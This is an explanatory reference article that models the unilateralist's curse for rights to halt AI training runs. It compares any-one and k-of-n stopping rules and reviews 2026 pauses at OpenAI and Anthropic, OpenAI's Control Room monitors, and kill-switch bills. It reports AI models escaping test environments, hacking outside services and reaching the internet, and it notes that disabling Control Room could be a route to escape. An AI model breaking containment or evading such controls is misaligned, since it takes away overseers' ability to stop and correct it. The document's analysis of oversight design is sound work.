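# The unilateralist's curse and shared rights to halt AI work

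## What is the unilateralist's curse, and how does it favour stopping?

The unilateralist's curse is a bias that arises in a group when any one member can act, or can block an action, on their own estimate alone. Whoever holds the most extreme estimate decides for everybody, so the group acts (or fails to act) more often than its members' combined evidence would support. The philosophers who named the effect mostly had rash action in mind, such as a scientist publishing a dangerous result that every colleague would have withheld. The same bias affects groups whose members can each stop something. Some proposals for developing artificial intelligence safely would let individual employees halt work that alarms them, and the curse would then lead to too many stops.

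Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes one such arrangement in detail. In its hypothetical setting, the US government has taken control of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area, and runs it as a single project. If an engineer there suspected that a training run, the long computation that produces a model, was creating an extreme and imminent danger, they could order an immediate halt, however junior they were. One designated contact would carry out the order, and no superior would have to agree first. A report justifying the halt would then go to the compliance and risk monitoring teams, perhaps within the hour. The longer the pause lasted, the more senior the sign-off it would need, and the project's board would have the final say. At least one company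 already has the machinery for a fast halt. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system that tracks model workloads across the firm's research infrastructure, halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

Suppose five engineers on one run each have that power, and an evaluation gives an odd result. Four of them think the test is flawed, but the fifth thinks the model is hiding what it can do and stops the run. The fifth may well be right. But the run would have stopped if any one of the five had been worried enough, however good the other four's reasons were for continuing.

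A *halt right* is the power to stop or pause AI work without anyone else's consent. The five engineers are its *holders*, though a committee or an automated monitor can also be a holder. They work under an *any-one rule*, which means the work stops as soon as a single holder calls for it. A holder makes a *wrong stop* by halting work that should have continued, and a *missed stop* by letting work continue that should have been halted. The rule is judged against the *pooled judgement*, the decision the holders would reach from their combined evidence or their average estimate. A rule has a *bias toward stopping* if it produces more stops than the pooled judgement would. All of this assumes that people halt in good faith. Hastings-Woodhouse also worries about saboteurs who feign a safety concern, but that is a separate problem with different remedies.

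### The 2016 model

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, used a simple model. An initiative has a true value V, which is positive if the initiative would serve the common good and negative if it would harm the common good. Any of N agents can undertake it, and none knows V. Each agent's estimate equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent and average zero, and each agent goes ahead if their estimate is above zero.

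F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. One agent faced with a harmful initiative of value V holds back with probability F(−V). All N agents hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves this in an endnote and notes one exception. If errors have an upper limit and the initiative's harm exceeds it, no agent will misjudge the initiative badly enough to act.

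The effect is large even in small groups. With five agents and normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the chance that at least one acts reaches 50% when the true value is still about −1, one standard deviation below break-even. Bostrom and colleagues say that at a value of −1, a mistake becomes more likely than not with four agents, but the exact probability for four is 49.9%, so it takes five. In one of their examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth judges that the benefits exceed the costs and releases them, which lowers the temperature for all twenty.

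The agents in the model are unselfish, and each is as likely to underrate the initiative as to overrate it. The group is still biased toward action, because whether the initiative goes ahead depends only on the highest estimate. A project therefore cannot fix the problem by hiring more sincere people or by training each of them out of their personal biases.

### Auctions and juries

Oil engineers had met a version of this decades earlier and called it the winner's curse. In the 1950s and 1960s their companies bid for drilling rights in places such as the Gulf of Mexico, and engineers at Atlantic Richfield noticed that the tracts their firm won tended to hold less oil than it had expected. Thaler and Imas (2025) explain in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* that a firm wins the auctions in which its own geologists were especially hopeful, so these are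 not a random sample of the auctions it enters. Even if the bidders' estimates are right on average, the highest of them is probably too high, and the winner overpays.

Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, reports an experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson in which MBA students bid in 48 auctions for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the typical winner lost about $2. The most extreme member of a group can therefore err in one direction even when the group as a whole errs in the other. Similarly, if any member of staff can halt a training run, a large enough staff can stop sound work even when its members, on average, underestimate the risks.

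Thaler's survey also covers experiments by Kagel and Levin in which the number of bidders affected profits. Groups of three to five bidders made about 65% of the profit that theory predicts for fully rational bidders, while groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction where theory predicted a gain of $4.68. The problem is reversed when firms compete for a construction contract. The lowest bid wins, so the contract tends to go to the firm that has most underestimated its costs. Construction managers who took part in a laboratory auction of this kind did no better than students.

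Bostrom and colleagues distinguish the winner's curse from the unilateralist's curse by motive, since bidders want a bargain for themselves, whereas the agents in the 2016 model want what is good for everyone. The two also differ in feedback. Someone who wins a jar of coins at auction eventually counts the coins and learns whether the bid was too high. If a halted run never resumes, nobody sees how well it would have gone, and whoever used the right to halt it may get no evidence that the alarm was mistaken.

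All this seems to conflict with the common belief that larger groups judge better. That belief has a mathematical basis in a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the exact conditions. Each member of a group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. All members have the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group is (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1. For example, five voters who are each right 84.1% of the time produce a correct majority 96.9% of the time.

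Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as, in a sense, the obverse of this theorem. Even if people are equally competent and independent in both cases, a majority vote follows the median estimate, which becomes more stable as the group grows, while a rule that lets any one person decide follows the most extreme estimate, which tends to become more extreme. If work is worth +1 and estimates of its value scatter around that with a standard deviation of 1, the average estimate will be near +1 for a group of any size, but the lowest of five estimates will average −0.16 and the lowest of fifty −1.25. Adding people therefore improves a majority vote but makes sound work less likely to survive when any one person can veto it.

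### Spoilers, or the sign reversed

Most of the 2016 paper concerns people who act when they should have held back, but Bostrom and colleagues write that a similar problem arises when any one member of a group can "spoil" an initiative. Their first example comes from Norse myth, in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses. Other examples are a committee that needs every member present and a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it. The published version adds the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues call these cases "formally equivalent" to the original curse, except that the sign is reversed, and so include them under the same name.

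Stopping a run can be treated as an initiative whose value is minus the value of the run. A holder undertakes it when the run looks harmful, so the same formula applies. The paper proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less ready to act alone, whether by acting or by spoiling. It adds that the curse is milder where a decision can be undone but does not disappear, since people still waste resources on undoing mistakes and may fall into a tug-of-war.

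In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) later warned effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, about the reversed case. The post calls it the "bureaucrat's curse", a term it credits to Nick Beckstead. If everyone can veto everyone else and all follow their own best guess, the most pessimistic decision-maker determines what happens. MacAskill thought the movement was generally too cautious and recommended following the median view instead.

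The post describes informal vetoes that nobody granted, which the formal model does not cover. Someone circulates a plan, one person objects strongly, and going ahead then feels irresponsible even when it would be right. This is one insider's impression of one community, without a count of cases to support it. If it holds more widely, more people can stop a project in practice than have a written right to halt it, and the formula should use the larger number. Bostrom and colleagues had already described this phenomenon, and the term "unilateralist's curse" covers both acting alone and stopping others alone.

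### The any-one rule in figures

Suppose a training run has a true value of +1, so it should continue. Each holder estimates that value with a normally distributed error that has mean zero and standard deviation 1. A holder halts the run if their estimate is below zero. The figures that follow are this reference's own calculations from the model.

A single holder wrongly stops the run whenever their error is below −1, which happens 15.9% of the time. With N holders, the run continues only if none of them stops it, so the chance of a wrong stop is 1 − 0.841^N. An endnote to the working paper by Bostrom and colleagues gives the same expression for the probability that at least one agent misjudges a good initiative. One agent's misjudgment did no harm in the case they studied, because a single willing agent was enough for the initiative to go ahead. When any one holder can stop the run, such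 a misjudgment becomes the main drawback. Harmful work, of value −1, by contrast continues only if every holder misjudges it.

| Holders | Wrong stop of work worth +1, any-one rule | Missed stop of work worth −1, any-one rule | Either error, if holders act on their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 82.2% | about 1 in 100 million | 0.08% |

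Under this rule, five people who are each right about five times in six will stop a sound run more often than not. If they averaged their estimates first, they would stop it 1.3% of the time. The difference between those two rates is the bias toward stopping. In return, the rule protects very strongly against harmful work, which all five miss once in ten thousand cases, compared with 1.3% for the average. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the loss ratio (how many times worse a missed stop is than a wrong stop) and on whether a k-of-n rule, which requires several holders to agree, would protect nearly as well.

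The result depends heavily on the choice of +1. With five holders, the probability of a wrong stop is 84.2% for work worth only +0.5, 10.9% for work worth +2 and 0.7% for work worth +3. Multiplying each probability by the value lost gives an expected loss of about 0.42 at +0.5, 0.58 at +1, 0.22 at +2 and 0.02 at +3. The worked example is therefore close to the worst case for a group of this size, because the work is valuable enough for its loss to matter and close enough to zero for somebody to misjudge it as harmful. Very good work is fairly safe with five holders, but fifty would wrongly stop work worth +2 about 68% of the time.

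The chance of a wrong stop depends only on the ratio between the value of the work and the size of the errors, so halving every holder's error has the same effect as doubling the value. For work worth +1, halving the errors cuts the chance of a wrong stop from 57.8% to 10.9%. This is the best argument for better evaluations as a remedy, since they reduce wrong stops without removing anyone's right to halt the work.

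If all five holders overrate the work by 0.5, as people who have spent a year building it might, wrong stops fall to 29% and missed stops rise to about 0.3%. Similarly, Bostrom and colleagues note that where people are already too pessimistic about initiatives, the curse could usefully offset their pessimism, though they suspect this is rare. Excessive optimism may be less rare among AI developers judging their own models. Even then, the curse would offset it by the right amount only by luck, because the strength of the curse depends on the number of holders and not on how optimistic they are.

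### Correlated errors and repeated reviews

Independence is the assumption least likely to hold on a real project. Engineers on the same run read the same evaluation results and learned their methods from mostly the same literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and noise or heat as common causes that make people right or wrong together. A secret ballot does not remove the correlation, since two jurors who never speak can still believe the same lying witness. Bostrom and colleagues also accept in their working paper that real agents probably have overlapping information.

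Suppose the errors of any two of the five holders correlate at 0.5, as they would if each error were the sum of a part shared by all five and a part private to each, with equal variance. Wrong stops fall, but only to about 41%, because two or three holders now tend to raise false alarms over the same run and leave other runs alone. Missed stops rise about 150-fold, from 0.01% to about 1.5%, because one misleading piece of evidence can reassure all five holders at once. The correlation thus removes most of the protection that the extra holders gave against missed stops, but only a modest part of the wrong stops they added.

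Correlated errors also make pooling less accurate. A decision based on the average of five correlated estimates is wrong about 10% of the time in each direction, up from 1.3% when the errors are independent. The any-one rule is still biased toward stopping, but the gap is narrower, with wrongful stops 41% of the time against 10% for pooling. If the errors were perfectly correlated, all five holders would make the same judgment, and each kind of mistake would occur 15.9% of the time whichever rule the project used. No rule helps when a faulty test shows a dangerous capability that the model does not have, because most holders will believe the result and a majority vote will stop the run just as a single holder would.

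To get the level of protection in the independent figures, a project would need holders who look at different evidence in different ways. But the more it succeeds in finding them, the closer it also comes to the 57.8% rate of wrong stops.

The figures so far describe a single decision, but a halt right usually lasts through many. If a project is reviewed every month, a single holder who wrongly wants to halt sound work 1% of the time would cause a wrong stop in about one year out of nine. With fifty such holders who err independently, the chance that at least one wrongly halts the work is 39.5% at any given review and 99.8% over twelve reviews. On average, nearly five of the twelve reviews would end in a wrong stop. If the same person makes the same error each month, such as misreading the same graph, the wrong stops will be concentrated in fewer projects, but the average number across many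 projects will stay the same.

Automated monitors run into this problem sooner than people do because they decide more often. A monitor that checks a run every ten minutes and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will raise about five false alarms a year. If the monitor can stop the run by itself, each false alarm causes a wrong stop. Repeated checks also give holders and monitors more chances to catch a danger they missed the first time. Adding reviews, like adding holders, therefore reduces missed stops and increases wrong ones.

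### Disagreement about facts and about tolerable risk

In the model, everybody wants the same thing, and people differ only in their estimates of V. Real holders can also differ over how much risk is acceptable. Suppose all five engineers agree that continuing a run carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident. Four would accept any risk below 1 in 100, but the fifth would accept none above 1 in 10,000 and halts the run. Nobody has misjudged the probability, and sharing evidence about it would not change anyone's mind. Under the any-one rule, the strictest of the five decides. If there were fifty holders, the decision would rest with the strictest of them.

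Averaging loses much of its justification here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems apply only to decisions that can be factually correct or incorrect, and whether values or preferences can be correct is disputed. If there is no correct level of tolerance, the group's average tolerance is a compromise between its members and does not estimate anything. A halt that departs from that average is then not a wrong stop in the model's sense, although it may still be unfair to the other four. Someone who believes there is a right amount of caution can still fit the disagreement into the model. Bostrom and colleagues define value as contribution to the common good, so on that view a holder who weighs risks badly has made another kind of error about V.

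The two kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart from outside. Bostrom and colleagues encounter this problem with Security Council vetoes, some of which presumably follow national interests, while others may reflect a different estimate of the common good. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying it would impede peace talks. That is a claim about facts, but a government with an interest in the matter would also be expected to make it.

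A project can separate the questions by settling the tolerable risk beforehand. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board set acceptable thresholds, possibly stricter for an irreversible loss of control than for a concentration of power. She cites nuclear regulation as a precedent, where a reactor design must show an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. Once such a number exists, a holder only has to judge whether the run exceeds it, and any remaining disagreements are the kind the model describes. AI has few such numbers. The risk framework of the US standards agency NIST lets each organisation choose its own tolerance, and Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that the danger thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks were not always well defined. Without an agreed threshold, each holder applies their own, and when one of five halts a run, the other four may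 not know whether their colleague saw something they missed or is just less willing to take the risk.

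## Who can halt AI work today?

Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme lets an engineer on a hypothetical project stop a training run without asking anyone. In the long stops of 2026, by contrast, OpenAI paused work in August and again in September, and Anthropic put off training its next model. Both companies presented these stops as decisions of the whole firm. OpenAI's automated monitors, which can pause a single job without waiting for a person, come much closer to the any-one rule.

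### OpenAI's pause in August

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it stopped its most advanced models from producing output in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed each affected job to decide which could safely resume.

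In a second stop, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI was first going to use smaller runs to check how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

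Besides the hack, another reason was OpenAI's preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious risks. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical capabilities, and from then on it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

OpenAI attributes all these decisions to "we" and names no person or committee, so an outsider cannot tell whether one executive decided to pause, a group averaged its estimates, or any one of several people could have ordered the pause. Wrong stops are far more common under the last arrangement than under the other two.

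OpenAI said the halt caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. A significant number of jobs remained paused in mid-August because they did not yet meet the new security requirements, which included stronger isolation from the internet. OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so the halt had apparently paused some of that work too. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.) A mistaken halt can therefore also delay safety research, and a loss ratio that counts only lost commercial time would understate the harm.

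The August pause also does not fit well into a model where work either continues or stops. OpenAI judged that it was better to train the models two weeks later, in better-protected environments, than to continue immediately. Someone who thought the models were sound could have agreed with the pause, while someone who thought they were dangerous could have objected that two weeks was too short.

### The September pause

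OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment on the 20th. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. OpenAI had the right to halt its own model but took two and a half hours to do so, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. The kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

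Stopping evaluations, unlike stopping training, cuts off much of the evidence people use to judge whether a model is dangerous, so their estimates stay about as uncertain as before the pause. There was good reason to include evaluations here, since they also run the model and can go wrong. But a company that wants to know whether its alarm was justified will have to restart some testing before it restarts its other work.

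OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to ai-today.org's summary of its post. In the same post, OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, and it proposes common rules for when developers must show that their safeguards work. A company making that argument has an interest in presenting its own pauses as damaging. Still, halting both the training and the evaluation of its best models must have set OpenAI back, though the summary doesn't include an estimate of how much.

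### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and to improve its alignment, and was not responding to an incident.

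Anthropic delayed a pretraining run that had not begun, so nobody had to interrupt a running job. Its existing models stayed available, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to work such as alignment. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was defending the decision when he gave that estimate, but the staff transfer is a sacrifice no matter how close the race is.

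Anthropic set the standard itself, so it will also judge when the standard has been met. Amodei describes a company that set a requirement and found that it had fallen short of it, and his account gives no sign that one alarmed person overrode calmer colleagues. This is closer to the agreed thresholds that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends than to the any-one rule. Such a requirement can still be too strict or too lax, but hiring more people does not by itself make it stricter.

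Anthropic has adopted a second, shorter pause that takes effect without anyone raising an alarm. It will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The wait applies to sound and dangerous models alike, so it doesn't identify the dangerous ones by itself, but it gives staff two weeks to find and debate problems before the model starts to influence its successors. An engineer with doubts can raise them during the wait without having to stop anything.

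### Control Room and the monitors

OpenAI built Control Room, announced in November, to stop AI jobs quickly. OpenAI says it connects every job in its research infrastructure that uses output from a model, including jobs that train and evaluate models. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, each job has an identifier, which a monitoring system sends to Control Room to stop the job. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because of a cache in the permission check, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate.

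The 35 seconds start once a person or an automated system has decided to stop the job. The two and a half hours in September covered the whole time the agent ran, so the two figures aren't comparable. The August procedure gives a better idea of the full delay. Under it, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts paged the safety, security and research teams, who had another 30 minutes to investigate. Adding 35 seconds for the stop gives about an hour at worst, nearly all of it spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

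The paged teams also worked under a default that favoured stopping. OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they could not "conclusively determine" within half an hour that the alert was false. This rule would have them pause even when they agreed that an alert was probably false and the possible harm was small, although a decision based on their combined evidence might well be to continue. This bias toward stopping does not come from the number of holders, since it would also affect a team of one.

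Having three teams could lead to more needless pauses, depending on whether one team can clear an alert for all three, which OpenAI left open in August. Suppose each team independently clears 90% of false alarms in time. If one clearance is enough, the teams will pause work over 0.1% of false alarms. If all three teams must clear an alert, they will pause work over about 27% of them. The second arrangement is equivalent to the any-one rule, because a single team's failure to clear an alert is enough to pause work.

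By November, monitors could halt training without waiting for a person, which they could not do before, so they count as full holders of the right to halt work. According to 凤凰网, models that check the reasoning and actions of a model in training can raise an alert or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. The Japanese site 日本時事新聞 gives an example in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains its models in environments with no internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

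An automatic stop suits a breach of this sort. Whether a model has reached the internet is a question of fact that leaves little room to disagree about how much risk is tolerable, and an hour's delay for deliberation could be harmful. It is much harder to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is hiding its abilities, so a monitor that paused work on that suspicion would be wrong more often. OpenAI appears to follow the same reasoning in separating alerts from direct pauses, although it sorts cases by risk rather than by how easy they are to judge.

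Monitoring also uses computing power, which a company may be short of, even on days when none of its automated holders halts anything. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used for the output being monitored, with wide variation between jobs.

A failure of Control Room itself can stop work. If it breaks down, or if someone shuts it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests that depend on it until service returns. 凤凰网 reports that this default covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models (its most advanced ones) and that the company is extending it to other research. If jobs kept running whenever Control Room was down, disabling it would be a way to escape control. But the default can also cause a wrong stop that no holder judged necessary. An outage rate of 0.1% would stop every frontier research job for nearly nine hours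 a year.

Anyone with the technical access to switch Control Room off can halt all that research at once, whether or not the company has authorized them to. A count of who can halt work would miss these people if it included only those with a formal right to pause jobs.

### Permission to continue

A person also holds a halt right if the work needs their approval. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. It doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as in those industries, because new and complex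 behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

Under such a requirement, the run stops unless someone accepts the documentation, so any reviewer whose signature is required can halt it by refusing to sign. If three reviewers must all sign, and each wrongly refuses a sound run 5% of the time, independently of the others, they will block about 14% of sound runs. If blocking a run instead took a majority of the three, they would block fewer than 1%. Whether safety cases lead to shared halt rights therefore depends on how a company counts its reviewers' votes, which a proposal focused on the documents' content can easily leave unsettled.

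Existing frameworks supply some of the standards such reviewers would apply. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still bases its handling of the most serious risks on its older Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not rely on the legal thresholds for computing power. Two conscientious reviewers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same run if each applied a different framework.

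### A halt right for the government

Two members of the US House of Representatives want someone outside the companies to hold a right to halt AI work as well. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). That duty alone would not give anyone a new right to halt AI work, but it would require companies to have a working switch. Events in September showed that companies cannot assume they have one.

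The bill's other main provision does create a halt right. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. The department could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The July hack would presumably have qualified. But "risky" is open to interpretation, so officials who tolerate less risk than a developer could order a shutdown even when both agree on the facts.

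The department would not need a company's agreement to halt work, so it would be one more holder of the right to halt, in addition to any inside the company. In the five-engineer example, adding a sixth holder who acts on an independent estimate raises the chance of wrongly stopping work worth +1 from 57.8% to 64.5%. Officials would probably rely on much of the same evidence as the company, so they might add fewer wrong stops than that, but also less protection. They would have no stake in the company's next release, though, which may make them readier to act when its staff are too optimistic.

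The Act remains a proposal. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a separate kill switch bill on 16 September. The day before, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that there was no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills from Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley.

### Where the any-one rule already applies

OpenAI's monitors already follow the any-one rule, at least for the risks on which they may pause a job directly. The rule is tolerable because each alarm stops so little. Suppose 1,000 jobs each have a monitor that raises five false alarms in a year of running, and each false alarm halts work for an hour. If a monitor can pause only its own job, each job loses five hours a year, or 0.06% of its time. If any monitor could stop all 1,000 jobs, false alarms would keep the whole operation idle for more than a third of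 the year, even though the monitors were just as accurate.

The right of individual employees to halt AI work is mostly a proposal. OpenAI's August procedure goes part of the way, since it expects paged teams to pause work they cannot clear, but they act on a monitor's alarm rather than a concern of their own. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any engineer on the project order a halt over such a concern, a power that workers in some other industries already have. That order would stop an entire training run, so a false alarm would disrupt far more work than one from a monitor, which would stop only one job among a thousand.

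## When should one person's alarm be enough to stop the work?

If any one engineer can stop a training run, the project will stop many runs that should continue and miss very few that should stop. Requiring a second or third alarm reduces the first error but increases the second, and with the same people and evidence, the project can't reduce both at once. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that the same tradeoff applies to committees, which accept fewer bad projects but reject more good ones when they require more members to agree.

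Their earlier paper, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), works this out for two reviewers. It compares a hierarchy, in which both must approve a project, with a polyarchy, in which one approval is enough. Suppose each reviewer approves 84.1% of good projects and 15.9% of bad ones. The hierarchy accepts 70.8% of the good projects and 2.5% of the bad, while the polyarchy accepts 97.5% of the good and 29.2% of the bad. The any-one rule is a hierarchy in this sense because work continues only if every holder allows it.

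The table extends the comparison to five holders who judge independently and are each right 84.1% of the time, as in the earlier worked example. All figures in this section without a cited source, including those in the table, are this reference's own calculations.

| Alarms needed to stop | Wrong stops | Missed stops | Best rule when loss ratio × prior odds of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% | 149 to 4,194 |
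| 2 of 5 | 18.1% | 0.28% | 5.3 to 149 |
| 3 of 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.19 to 5.3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.28% | 18.1% | 0.007 to 0.19 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% | 0.0002 to 0.007 |

Requiring a second alarm is worthwhile over a wide range of conditions. It lowers the rate of wrong stops by about 40 percentage points and raises the rate of missed stops by about a quarter of a point. Take 100 sound runs and 100 dangerous ones, and suppose a missed stop is 20 times as bad as a wrong stop. The any-one rule then does as much harm as 58 wrong stops, the 2-of-5 rule as much as 24, and a majority vote as much as 65. The majority vote makes the fewest mistakes of the three but does the most harm, because more of its mistakes are missed stops.

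### How many alarms are enough?

The last column of the table comes from a derivation. Let q be the chance that a holder is right and p = 1 − q the chance that they are wrong, whether the run is sound or dangerous. Suppose k of the n holders raise the alarm, and the others look at the evidence and do not.

If the run is dangerous, the k holders who report danger are right and the other n − k are wrong, which happens with probability q^k × p^(n−k). If the run is sound, the k are wrong and the others are right, which happens with probability p^k × q^(n−k). Dividing the first probability by the second gives (q/p)^(2k−n), the factor by which the holders' reports multiply the odds of danger.

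The odds before anyone reports are the prior odds. A 1% chance of danger, for example, means odds of 1 to 99. Stopping is the better choice when the loss ratio times the updated odds is greater than 1, so k alarms justify a stop when

loss ratio × prior odds > (q/p)^(n−2k).

With q at 84.1%, q/p is about 5.3. The exponent for one alarm among five is 3, and 5.3 cubed is about 149. At even prior odds, one alarm is therefore enough only if a missed stop is more than about 149 times as bad as a wrong stop. Two alarms are enough if a missed stop is more than about 5.3 times as bad.

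The bar for one alarm is so high because four calm colleagues are evidence of safety. Each is as competent as the person who raised the alarm, so each calm report divides the odds of danger by 5.3, the same factor by which an alarm multiplies them. The alarm cancels out one calm report and leaves three. If the run had an even chance of being dangerous before anyone looked, that chance falls to about 0.7% after one alarm and four calm reports. Halting can still be right at that point, but only because the possible loss is so large.

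Few projects would start a run that they thought had an even chance of being dangerous. If one run in 100 is dangerous, a lone alarm among five holders justifies a stop only when the loss ratio exceeds about 14,800. Two alarms justify one only when the ratio exceeds 525, and three only when it exceeds about 19. People who agree on the loss ratio can therefore favour different rules because they disagree about how common danger is. If the loss ratio times the prior odds is above 4,194, the project should cancel the work rather than hand out halt rights, since the run would not be justified even if none of the five holders raised an alarm.

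Under this condition, a lone alarm is less persuasive when the holders are more accurate, because the others' lack of alarm is then stronger evidence of safety. If each of the five is right 97.7% of the time, one alarm justifies stopping at even odds only if the loss ratio is at least about 79,000. If each is right only 60% of the time, a ratio of 3.4 is enough. But above a ratio of 7.6, the project should stop whatever the members of that weaker group report, so the group would hardly be worth consulting.

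Adding holders also raises the loss ratio needed to justify stopping on a lone alarm. With ten holders as accurate as the original ones, and even prior odds, that ratio is about 625,000. Solving the condition for k gives the number of alarms that should stop the work. It is half the group minus an allowance that depends on the stakes and the holders' accuracy but not on the size of the group. If the loss ratio times the prior odds is 100, the allowance is about 1.4 people. A group of five should then stop on two alarms and a group of fifty on 24, whereas the any-one rule would stop either group on one.

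### What decision theory adds

Nitzan and Paroush (1984) proved a more general version of this condition in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*. In their setting, a decision-maker choosing between two options consults several experts, who may differ in skill but judge independently. The best rule weights each expert's vote by the logarithm of the odds that the expert is right, then adds the weighted votes and two constants, one for the prior odds and one for the payoffs. If the experts are equally skilled, their weights are equal and the rule only compares the number of votes with a threshold. The inequality above is that corollary in different notation.

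A simple majority is the best rule in their framework when the experts are equally skilled and the two constants cancel out. Bostrom and colleagues suggest majority voting as one remedy for the unilateralist's curse, and in their five-agent simulation its payoff is close to that of someone who knows the true value. In their model, though, the size of a harm is part of the true value V, so a very harmful initiative is also very easy to recognise. The loss ratio matters most when a grave danger looks no worse in the evidence than a mild one, for example when either might show up only as a slightly abnormal test result.

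Differences in skill can justify acting on one person's alarm. Suppose an expert disagrees with four colleagues who are each right 84.1% of the time. At even odds and with equal losses, the expert would have to be right about 99.9% of the time to outweigh them, whether raising the alarm or staying calm. If wrongly continuing is 20 times as bad as wrongly stopping, an expert who is right 97.5% of the time can justify a stop while all four colleagues are calm. If the person raising the alarm were only as accurate as the colleagues, wrongly continuing would have to be 149 times as bad.

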